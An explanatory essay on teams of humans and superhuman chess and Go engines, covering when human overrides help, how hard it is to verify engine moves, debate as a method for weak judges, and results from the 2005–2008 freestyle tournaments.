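# Human overrides and concept transfer in teams of humans and superhuman game engines

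## Engines, human-engine teams and the two questions

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose or evaluate moves. The best are superhuman, meaning stronger than the best human players under normal match conditions. This has been true for about twenty years in chess and about ten in Go. People still play with engines, against them and under their instruction. Because these games have a definite result and every move is recorded, they provide many years of fairly clean evidence about what happens when people work with a machine much better than they are.

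The evidence bears on two questions: whether a person who can overrule a much stronger engine still improves the result, and whether a person can check, or learn, a move that he or she could not have found. The answer may be yes to one and no to the other. A player might help a team by sensing which of two engines to trust in a given position, without understanding either engine's moves. Another might learn a great deal from an engine but only make the result worse by overruling it.

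A centaur is a team of a human and one or more engines in which the human makes the final decision. An override occurs when the human plays a move other than the engine's top-ranked one. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, traces the idea of the centaur to Garry Kasparov, who introduced "advanced chess" in 1998 as a contest between single players, each using engines to extend their analysis. The hope was that the engine would calculate tactics and the human would supply strategic judgement. Freestyle chess, in which players may use any help, including several engines and other people, came later and produced most of the famous centaur results.

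The name now causes some confusion because, since 2024, "freestyle chess" has also meant Chess960. In that game the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and players, unlike centaurs, get no engine help. *Magnus Carlsen wins 2026 FIDE Freestyle World Championship* (Behrend, 2026) reports on the first world championship that FIDE, the international chess federation, recognised under the freestyle name. FIDE had already held world championships in the same game under an older name, Fischer Random.

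### How an engine chooses a move

Most chess programs combine a search through possible continuations with an evaluation function that scores the positions where the search stops. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) credits this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, though Claude Shannon had described much the same design in 1950.

A rule called minimax joins the two parts. The program assumes that each side will pick the continuation best for itself, and carries the numbers back to the present position on that assumption. Suppose a program is weighing two moves, A and B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth +0.2 and +0.1 (in pawns, from the program's side). The opponent will choose the second, so A is worth +0.1. After B, the first reply the program examines leads to −3. B is therefore worth −3 at most, and the program can drop it without looking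 at the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, returns the same answer as full minimax, usually with far less work.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Stockfish, the strongest of the traditional engines, as alpha-beta search plus evaluation rules that human experts wrote, with the score in hundredths of a pawn. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but its developers began moving to a small neural network for evaluation later in 2020, and the hand-written rules are now gone.

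Minimax never worked well in Go, and Plaat dates the break to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search arrived. It samples continuations instead of trying to cover all of them, so it deliberately skips moves. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, combined it with deep neural networks, and its successor AlphaZero reduced the design to one network and one search. The network takes a position $s$ and produces two things. The policy $P(s,a)$ is a probability for each legal move $a$, in effect a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The value is an estimate of the final result. The search then grows a tree one position at a time. At each position already in the tree it follows the move that maximises

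$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far behind that move, $N(s,a)$ is how often the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is how often the search has passed through the position, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The right-hand term is large for a move that the policy favours and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as visits pile up. On reaching a new position the program runs the network on it and adds the resulting value to the averages along the path. After enough rounds of this it plays the move with the most visits. In training, the program plays itself, and the network learns to predict both where the search ended up spending its visits and who won. Leela Chess Zero, usually just Leela, is an open-source engine of the same design.

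Either kind of engine gives a person a move, a score and a main line of expected play, but not the reasons a chess teacher would give. The engine's reasons for the move are spread over a very large number of discarded continuations, and in Leela's case some of them are not in the search tree at all. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 study of Leela's network in which activations tied to future moves causally affected the current choice, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on those activations) recovered the best move two turns ahead. So the network does some lookahead before the search begins, which even a complete printout of the tree would not show.

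Engines also differ from people in more than how far ahead they see. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and tested how well each version predicted the moves of human players at different levels. The stronger versions predicted better for players of almost every level. Reducing an engine's depth therefore makes it worse at chess without making it play more like a person, even a weak one. This suggests that imagining a better version of themselves may not help people follow an engine's play.

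### Elo ratings and the size of the gap

Players and engines both carry Elo ratings. On the Elo scale the difference $D$ between two ratings predicts the higher-rated side's expected score $E$, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 100-point advantage gives 0.64. At 800 points the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker side should score about one point, which might be one win or two draws.

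Judging by published ratings, the present gap is about that size. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, still the world's top player, at 2804 in December 2026, his lowest rating since November 2010. CCRL, a volunteer group that plays engines against one another, rated Stockfish at roughly 3650 on its list for standard chess in November. The difference is about 850 points, which gives Stockfish an expected score a little above 0.99.

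That subtraction is less reliable than it looks because the two numbers come from separate pools. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other players in its pool. If CCRL added 500 points to every engine on its list, the predictions for games between those engines would stay the same. Absolute ratings can also differ widely between engine lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on the group's Chess960 list and 3829 on its list for another variant with shuffled starting positions. The gap is 264 points, although the stated error margin on each rating is under ten points. Putting human and engine ratings on the same scale would take many serious games between top players and top engines, and there have been almost none since 2006.

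It seems safe to treat 850 as a rough figure, and nobody disputes that engines are stronger than humans. Handicap games are a cruder measure, but they avoid the problem of pools and also show engines ahead. As early as 2007, the engine Rybka won a match against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest despite starting a pawn down.

### When engines passed people

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, 3½–2½ in May 1997, but Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik still drew their matches with leading programs in 2002 and 2003. In the last serious contests, the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's number seven, 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, 4–2 in late 2006 without losing a game. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals,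 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat recalls that experts had expected to wait at least another decade for this. In 2017, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play alone.

Advanced chess began in 1998 and the best-known freestyle tournaments began in 2005, when the gap between engines and the best humans was small or doubtful. On the Swedish rating list for chess programs, which its testers had calibrated against human games in 2000, no engine passed 2900 until June 2006, when the best humans were rated around 2800. By the Elo formula, an engine with that 100-point lead would score 0.64 points per game against its human partner. Today's engines would score about 0.99. A centaur's success in 2005 is therefore good evidence about teams of near-equals, but rather weak evidence about teams with a modern engine.

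### Augmentation, synergy and the three baselines

"The team did well" can mean two quite different things. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the engine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write $P(X)$ for the performance of a configuration $X$, with $H$ for the human, $A$ for the machine and $H+A$ for the two together:

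$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H),\,P(A)\}$$

Suppose that, against the same field of opponents, a player alone scores 20%, an engine alone 70% and the two together 60%. Augmentation is 40 points, because the team scores that much more than the player alone. Synergy is minus 10, because the team scores less than the engine alone, and the player would have done better to play the engine's moves. Someone who measured only the player and the team would find the gain but miss the loss. A claim of synergy therefore requires measuring the human alone, the engine alone and the team.

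With a superhuman engine the maximum is always $P(A)$, so the engine-alone baseline is nearly all that matters. It is also the baseline that researchers most often leave out. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments from many fields and found augmentation on average but no synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research group, has 1,955 comparisons of a human-AI combination with a human alone, but only 171 that also measured the AI alone. In the larger set, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set, it fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better partner. Results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular pairing, but they show how much the conclusion can depend on whether the AI was also measured alone. Chess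 research has a similar gap. Of the 84 recent studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, seven evaluated how well humans and machines complement each other, and even for those the survey's coding does not separate augmentation from synergy.

For a fair baseline, the engine playing alone should also be the same version as the team's engine and have the same machine and thinking time. If a centaur running three engines on a fast computer is compared with one engine on a laptop, the human gets credit for gains that came from the hardware.

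Game results are a safe measure of team performance, but they accumulate slowly, especially between strong sides that mostly draw. Many studies therefore measure move quality instead, using an engine to estimate how much expected result each move gives up compared with the engine's best move. If the same engine also advised the team, running at the same strength, it will always score an override as neutral or a mistake, so the study cannot detect synergy. The judging engine has to be clearly stronger than the adviser for the test to be meaningful.

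A centaur team whose human accepts every engine move and contributes nothing else will match the engine, for a synergy of zero. To get above zero, the human's overrides must gain more than they lose, or the human must add something else, such as a good choice of engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that gaining from overrides gets harder as the engine's lead over the human grows, because there are fewer engine moves left to improve on and just as many to spoil. They call human intervention in this regime an "asymmetric error channel". They also think the human contribution can shift to other tasks, such as selecting and configuring engines. They argue these points rather than measure them, but the claim about overrides is hard to doubt if engines are better in every kind of position, which can be tested.

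The question about learning needs a different measure. When researchers teach grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero, they measure what the grandmasters can do afterwards without the machine, and there is no engine-alone score for that. Ciancarini and Pareschi conclude that such studies can establish augmentation, by comparing the same people before and after, but never synergy. Verification, which means establishing that a proposed move is good without having found it oneself, has features of both cases. It happens during play, as an override does, but it depends on what the person understands. A player who accepts a good move on trust leaves the same game record as one who has checked it.

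## When a weaker partner's override helps, and what checking a move requires

Whether a human's overrides gain more than they lose depends on how often they are right and on what is at stake each time. Let $p$ be the probability that an override is right, $g$ what it gains when right, and $l$ what it costs when wrong, with both stakes in points of expected score. The value of an override is then

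$$V = pg-(1-p)\,l$$

which is above zero only if $p$ exceeds

$$p^{*}=\frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a right override gains 0.10 points and a wrong one loses 0.10, the human has to be right half the time to break even. If a right override gains only 0.02 and a wrong one still loses 0.10, the human has to be right 83% of the time. In the second case, a player who got eight out of ten overrides right would gain 0.16 points and lose 0.20.

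These figures are only illustrative, but in most cases overriding a modern engine probably risks much more than it could gain. When such an engine misses the best move, its choice is usually nearly as good, so even a correct override gains little, while a bad one may lose the game.

The effect over many decisions also depends on how often the human overrides. For tasks where every answer is simply right or wrong, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, write the change in accuracy as

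$$\Delta A = \text{override rate}\times(\text{rescue rate}-\text{regression rate})$$

The rescue rate is the share of overrides that replace a wrong answer with a right one, and the regression rate is the share that do the reverse. In Ma and Zhang's study, three language models answered 150 competition mathematics questions by majority vote over 16 attempts. A helper model could replace the winning answer if enough of its own eight attempts agreed on a different one. When helpers were less accurate than the model they were helping, regressions outnumbered rescues if the rule required five or six matching attempts, and rescues slightly outnumbered regressions if it required seven or eight. None of these net effects was distinguishable from zero, and under the strictest rule the weaker helpers overrode on only two questions. A weak partner who overrides only when very sure may therefore do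 no damage, but will have few chances to help.

### Why disagreement favours the stronger partner

Suppose a position has one right move. The human finds it with probability $h$ and the engine with probability $e$, and their errors are independent. The human alone is right with probability $h(1-e)$, and the engine alone with probability $e(1-h)$. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the human is

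$$p=\frac{h(1-e)}{h(1-e)+e(1-h)}$$

If a human finds the right move 60% of the time and an engine finds it 90% of the time, then in 100 positions only the human will be right in about 6 and only the engine in about 36. The human is therefore right in 6 of the 42 positions where only one of them is right, or 14%. If the same human is paired with an engine that is right 99% of the time, the counts are 0.6 and 39.6, and the human's share falls to 1.5% even though the human plays just as well.

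The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that the human is right in a disagreement are the human's own odds of finding the move, $h/(1-h)$, divided by the engine's, $e/(1-e)$. Since an override breaks even at odds of $l/g$, it pays only if

$$\frac{h}{1-h} > \frac{l}{g}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}$$

If a correct override gains as much as a wrong one loses, the human must be more accurate than the engine for overriding to help. If a correct override gains 0.02 and a wrong one loses 0.10, a human overriding an engine that is 90% accurate would need better than 45 to 1 odds of being right, or an accuracy of about 98%.

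In practice, human and engine errors are correlated. A position that is hard for the engine, perhaps because the point of a move lies thirty moves ahead, is usually hard for a person too. If the human fails whenever the engine fails, no override can be right. The human can also tend to succeed where the engine fails, but this helps only modestly. Suppose the 60% human finds the right move in all ten positions that the 90% engine gets wrong. The human still fails in 40 of the 100 positions, and the engine is right in all 40. The human is therefore right in 10 of the 50 disagreements, or 20%, compared with 14% when errors are independent. Whatever the correlation, the engine alone is right more often than the human alone, by exactly $e-h$.

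A weaker partner therefore has to choose which disagreements to act on. Suppose that in some recognisable kind of position the engine is right only half the time and the human 80% of the time. The human is then right in 80% of disagreements there, just short of the 83% in the lopsided example, and it hardly matters how weak he or she is elsewhere. Such occasions are usually called "broken leg" cases, a name given by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Chess has no exact counterpart, because the engine is given the whole position. But a player may know that this engine handles a certain kind of position badly, that the opponent is short of time, or that a draw is enough to win the tournament.

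Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove generally that, for yes-or-no decisions, a team beats both partners if and only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones, provided that the machine is more accurate than the human and the human never departs from an answer on which both agree. They also counted overrides in seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies) and made a final decision. An override here means that the clinician kept the original diagnosis when the AI disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

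| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Clinician right, all disagreements | Clinician right, overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 44 | 46 |
| ECG | 59 | 70 | 66 | 32 | 41 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 32 | 39 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 43 | 49 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79 | 78 | 88 | 52 | 83 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 55 | 59 |
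| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77 | 73 | 80 | 58 | 79 |

By the arithmetic above, the figures for all disagreements must favor the stronger partner, but that arithmetic does not determine the last column. In every study, the clinicians were right more often when they held firm than in disagreements overall, so they had some sense of when to insist. In the four studies where the AI was the better diagnostician, that sense was too weak to make them right even half the time when they held firm, and the team did worse than the AI alone.

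Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts do not fit that explanation very well. In those four studies, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements and seldom gave up a correct one. Most of the damage came from rejecting correct advice. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made them stubborn, and a chess player who sees the engine's move before forming an opinion could well defer too much instead.

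### The argument that the human can always defer

There is a simple argument that a team can never do worse than its engine. The human can play the engine's move every time, which gives the engine's result, and the option to override cannot hurt someone who uses it only when it helps.

More information never lowers the expected result of someone who weighs it perfectly, because they can ignore whatever is useless. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) state this result in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. For everyone else, they split the effect of advice into two parts: the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, and a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the advice.

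The bad use they model is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as separate evidence when both rest on the same facts. Suppose a player thinks a sacrifice has a 70% chance of working because the enemy king is exposed, and a program gives 70% for the same reason. If the player treats these estimates as independent, he multiplies the odds, 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, and arrives at 84%, even though the program has added no new evidence. In the model, if human and machine knowledge overlap enough, an assisted human is never the best arrangement. It is better for the human to decide alone when the machine is weak and for the machine to decide alone when it is strong. With less overlap, the assisted human does best in a middle range of machine strength, but the machine alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. This result is theoretical and depends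 on people neglecting correlation as much as the model assumes.

Confidence is a poor guide to when a player should override, even if it is calibrated. Calibrated partners are right 70% of the time when they are 70% sure, and likewise at every other level of confidence. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn such partners' stated confidences into a yes-or-no decision. It shows that, in some situations, any such rule does worse than the least accurate partner, unless it essentially always defers to the same partner.

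A well-calibrated player who is 95% sure is right 95% of the time over all such occasions, but not necessarily on those where a strong partner disagrees. If the partner is an engine that is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds that the player is right when they disagree are 19 to 99, or about 16%.

The theorem has one exception. A calibrated partner who is completely certain is always right, so it is safe to let the human overrule only the engine's obvious mistakes. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee for any such rule, but a particular rule may still work well with a particular pair. Peng and colleagues point out that collaboration can succeed with data on how often each partner is right, given what the other thinks. A chess team could collect such data by checking its past overrides with a stronger engine.

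People do not always defer when they should. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) recounts an experiment in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements, even though the researchers had told them that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. The argument from deferral therefore sets a minimum for what a team could achieve, but a team may still fall below it.

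### Refuting a move and proving one

Knowing when to defer would be easy if the human could check the engine's moves, but it is much easier to refute a bad move than to prove that a move wins. A refutation takes only one good reply, while a proof needs an answer to every reply. If White leaves the queen where a pawn can take it, a beginner can refute the move just by seeing the capture.

*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) defines such a proof as a tree of positions that contains one move wherever the winner is to play and every legal move wherever the opponent is. If the opponent has 30 legal replies at each of ten turns, the tree has $30^{10}$ lines, or about $6\times10^{14}$. A person who checked one line per second would need about 19 million years. If the tree also had to include 30 moves at each of the winner's ten turns, it would have $30^{20}$ lines.

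Forcing moves are easier to verify because they limit the opponent's replies. If every move in the line is a check that leaves two legal replies, ten turns make 1,024 lines, most of them short, and a strong player may be able to work through them. People can therefore often verify an engine's combination, even a startling one, but can seldom verify a quiet move. Refutations also vary in how hard they are to verify. Anyone can see the refutation when the reply takes a queen, but if the reply wins only after twenty quiet moves, showing that it wins takes a proof as large as any other.

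Most engine recommendations are even harder to check, because the usual claim is only that a move is slightly better than the alternatives. Proving that requires a lower limit on the value of that move and an upper limit on the value of every other move. Kharma and Schintke need two proofs to establish the exact value of a Go board, one that Black can win by at least that margin and one that White can prevent Black from winning by more.

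Computers have carried out complete proofs for small games, but these can take a lot of computation. The proof in *Othello is Solved* (2023) required searching about $1.5\times10^{18}$ positions for a game on 64 squares. In Go, Kharma and Schintke's program needs 16 minutes on six processor threads to solve a five-by-five board. The largest boards they solved have 30 points, and a full board has 361. For chess, tables of perfect play cover endings with up to seven pieces.

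One of the small Go proofs also shows the risk of checking by rules of thumb. Players learn early not to fill in their own eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive, and a teacher would mark such a move as a mistake. But on a one-by-twelve board, a winning sequence for Black includes a move that fills Black's own eye and lets White capture three stones at once. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and the sacrifice works by changing which positions can occur later. When the program skipped eye-filling moves to save time, it could not find the win.

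### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so its results apply to versions of chess and Go played on boards of any size. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine, 2001) surveys these results. In generalised chess, the board has $n$ by $n$ squares, and each side has one king and a number of other pieces that grows with the board. The problem is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is complete for exponential time, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time. Therefore, no method can decide every position in less than exponential time, and this conclusion does not depend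 on any unproved assumption.

How hard a game is to solve depends heavily on the details of its rules. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, explain that chess with a draw rule like the fifty-move rule, scaled up with the board, is complete for PSPACE instead, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A ban on repeating positions makes chess harder again, because the players have to keep track of the whole game. Bläser and Czerner prove a similar result for Go under Chinese rules if the problem includes a compact description of the earlier positions. The version without that description is still open, more than forty years after Robson posed it.

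A sudoku may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution quickly. Problems with short, quickly checkable solutions form the class NP. If every won position in generalised chess had a short written proof, chess would belong to NP, but most theorists think that very unlikely, even for the version with the draw rule.

The theorems concern the worst positions on ever larger boards, so they don't establish how hard a particular position is on an ordinary board, where chess is a finite problem. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein admitted that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from a reasonable start. A large number of possible moves doesn't prove that a game is hard either. Fraenkel has pointed out that nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, can have more possible moves than chess and still has an easy winning strategy. Chess may also have a simple strategy that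 nobody has found. But the theorems make it very unlikely that a weaker player could have a general shortcut for confirming any good move on a board of any size.

### Debate as a way of checking

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for judges much weaker than the systems they judge, with Go as one example. A novice who cannot assess a move recommended by AlphaZero can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best counter, then ask the first copy for an answer, and continue until the game ends. The novice then needs only to know the rules and count the score. The novice follows just one line of the game tree and relies on the two copies to have chosen the strongest moves for each side.

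The same method works for some questions that are not games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, one more than the true figure, and Bob disputes it. Alice has to say how many lie below 500 and how many above. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then divides that half the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and tests that one number, without having to count the primes.

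Irving and colleagues use complexity classes to describe how much debate helps a judge. A judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in NP after hearing a single answer with its supporting evidence. If the same judge hears a debate of reasonable length between perfect debaters, they can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

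The method's central assumption is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could defend a false claim and win. In chess, a grandmaster who is a pawn down will usually still beat an amateur. A player who doubts an engine's move therefore learns very little by taking the other side and losing, since they would probably have lost even if the move was bad. Finally, the debaters must want opposite results, because if both can gain by agreeing on a falsehood, neither has a reason to expose it.

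Two copies of one engine are equally strong, as required, but they share their blind spots. If neither copy sees the refutation, the judge sees a well-played game and reaches the wrong verdict. A second engine of a different design would give some protection against these correlated errors. Ma and Zhang found something comparable in mathematics. Asking the same model to reason again rarely changed its answer, whereas having it write a program and running that program corrected 2.8 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.7, under a rule that required five of eight results to match. They did not isolate the cause, but taking a different route to the answer seems to have helped more than repeating the first.

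The result of a single game is also weak evidence of whether a particular move was good. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an amateur can easily see who won but will find it hard to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game available. The problem is worse in chess because strong engines mostly draw with each other. If a move lowers the expected score by 0.02 points, the game will probably end in a draw whether the engine plays it or not.

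Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the original debate scheme may also require an enormous amount of computation from the honest side. They give protocols in which the honest debater has the advantage even with limited computing time. Games remain the favourable case because the rules determine who has won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that few problems take the form of a two-player game with a winner and a loser.

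### Predicting the result without predicting the move

People who cannot check an engine's moves can still expect it to win. Arbital, a site where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, calls this state of knowledge *Vingean uncertainty*. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. As a program gets stronger, its next move becomes harder to predict, while the result becomes easier to predict.

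The essay uses a thought experiment to separate predicting a player's next move from predicting the result of the game. An observer gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players in every position, but the forecast of the result is very different because RandomBlue will soon play a terrible move.

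A move that the observer thought unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue plays it. If Deep Blue plays it, the move probably has a strength that the observer missed, and the observer should expect to lose sooner. An odd-looking move from a much stronger engine is therefore, on its own, a reason for a human partner to defer, even though people are most tempted to override such moves.

The inference depends on how strong the engine is in the position at hand. In positions that the engine handles badly, a strange move may be no better than one of RandomBlue's, and someone who cannot check the move could not tell the difference. Arbital notes an exception for games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and a stronger player cannot surprise them.

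People therefore usually trust an engine's moves because of its track record, not because they have verified the moves themselves. An engine that has chosen well in 99% of 10,000 decisions has made about 100 poor choices, and the record alone does not show which ones. The record justifies accepting the next move, but it cannot justify an override, which requires a reason to think the engine is wrong in this particular position. A player's own calculation will seldom supply that reason, since the engine has normally searched the same replies more deeply.

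Language models can now write an explanation for any move, but Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that these explanations can be fluent and still be wrong, or have no connection with how the engine chose the move. A player persuaded by one is relying on the explainer's track record instead of the engine's, and the explainer's is usually much shorter.

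## Tournaments of humans playing with engines

The first advanced chess match took place in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov, a leading Bulgarian grandmaster, with an hour per player for each game. Both had a computer with the engine Fritz 5 and the database program ChessBase 7, but they could look up past games only during the third and fourth games of the match. The Independent reported that each player won two games and the other two were drawn. Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off without computers.

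A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. He later said the results differed because the engine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are a small sample, but the explanation makes sense, because the better calculator has less of an advantage when an engine checks both players' calculations.

The organisers repeated the format in 1999, when Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. The Independent remarked that Anand was much more comfortable using a computer than Karpov. Anand was also one of the best rapid players in the world, so it is hard to tell how much his computer skills mattered. In both matches the two sides had the same kind of help, so the results compare two people using engines and can't show whether either person added anything to the engine.

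### The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments

Freestyle chess dropped the restrictions and even let engines enter on their own, so centaurs could face engines that had no human partner. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) reports time limits ranging from 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move to 90 minutes plus 30 seconds.

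The first tournament required untitled players to qualify and ended in knock-out matches. The fifth, sixth and eighth had an open qualifying stage and a final in which ten entrants all played one another. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the sixth, in June 2007, drew 112 entrants from 30 countries and had a $16,000 final.

The winners, in order, were ZackS, Zorchamp, Rajlich, Xakru, Flying Saucers, Rajlich again, Ibermax and Ultima. Zorchamp used Hydra, the special-purpose chess computer. The Rajlich team belonged to Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, the strongest engine on the market for most of this period. He may well have had versions of Rybka that nobody else could use, so two of the eight titles could be due as much to the engine as to the people.

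Unaided engines sometimes did very well. Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, won the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, but centaurs took the first four places in the final. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the correspondence chess grandmaster Arno Nickel attributed much of their success to their openings. Finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare for each opponent, which was much harder in the qualifier.

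Hardware mattered less than one might expect. A Danish finalist with an ordinary human rating of 2163 qualified on a dual-core machine that was below average for the field.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals of the first tournament, as ChessBase reported in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Later the same month, Hydra won its match against Michael Adams. Only one unaided machine reached the quarter-finals, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* describes how a grandmaster with a weaker computer outclassed it.

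The winner was a team called ZackS, which played so well that people suspected Kasparov of helping. The team was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary PCs. Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Stephen's was a little under 1400. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the score as 2½–1½.

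Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with at most three candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from moves their engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines. When one found a strong line, they studied it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They also said they knew how each engine evaluated certain types of position, and they prepared their openings thoroughly.

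The only decisive game of the final shows how this worked. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games and had found an important pawn advance, played on move 16, in a correspondence game. On move 23, almost every engine preferred a quiet pawn move. ZackS moved the queen instead, because they thought Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They played the engines' pawn move on the next turn. Four moves after the override, Fritz still scored the position slightly in Black's favour, but ZackS won on move 58. The override may have been good, but it mostly changed the order of two moves, and the win doesn't prove that it helped.

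The method also had limits. In an earlier round, ZackS reached complicated positions that they could not work out in the time available. In one, they made a mistake that they thought had probably left them in a losing position.

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov drew a general lesson from the tournament. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

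ZackS was an exception among early centaurs, which were generally teams of near-equals. Engines of 2005 were more than 1,000 rating points stronger than either of its amateur members, Cramton and Stephen, a wider gap than the one between Carlsen and Stockfish today. Their contribution was probably not superior chess judgement in the ordinary sense.

Kasparov's comparison of processes is harder to accept. He inferred from the result that the grandmasters' process was worse, but nobody had observed or measured that process. A single win decided the final, and in a large field some unlikely team may get through by luck. There is a little evidence that the team's success was more than luck. Cramton entered the eighth tournament in 2008 under another name, and ChessBase lists this entry among the ten finalists from a field of more than 90.

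### Measuring the moves instead of the results

*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) examined the quality of the moves in the 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS tournaments. The engine Rybka 3 scored every reasonable move in each position. A statistical model estimates how often a player with a given Elo rating would choose each of those moves. The model can then be used to find the rating that best fits the moves played in a set of games.

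Regan and colleagues did the same for 84 games between seven leading engines of 2007–08, and for 90 games from an engine championship in late 2013. Because the unaided engines played many more moves in long endings, they also give ratings that exclude moves after move 60.

| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
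| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The margins of error are about plus or minus 20 to 35 points. The teams therefore played better than the engines of their own day, by 121 points over all moves and 56 points over the first 60 moves. The engines of 2013 had nearly caught up with the teams, and Regan and colleagues conclude that the teams' lead "does not survive to today". The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they are for new engines and old teams, and a team in 2013 would have had the new engines as well.

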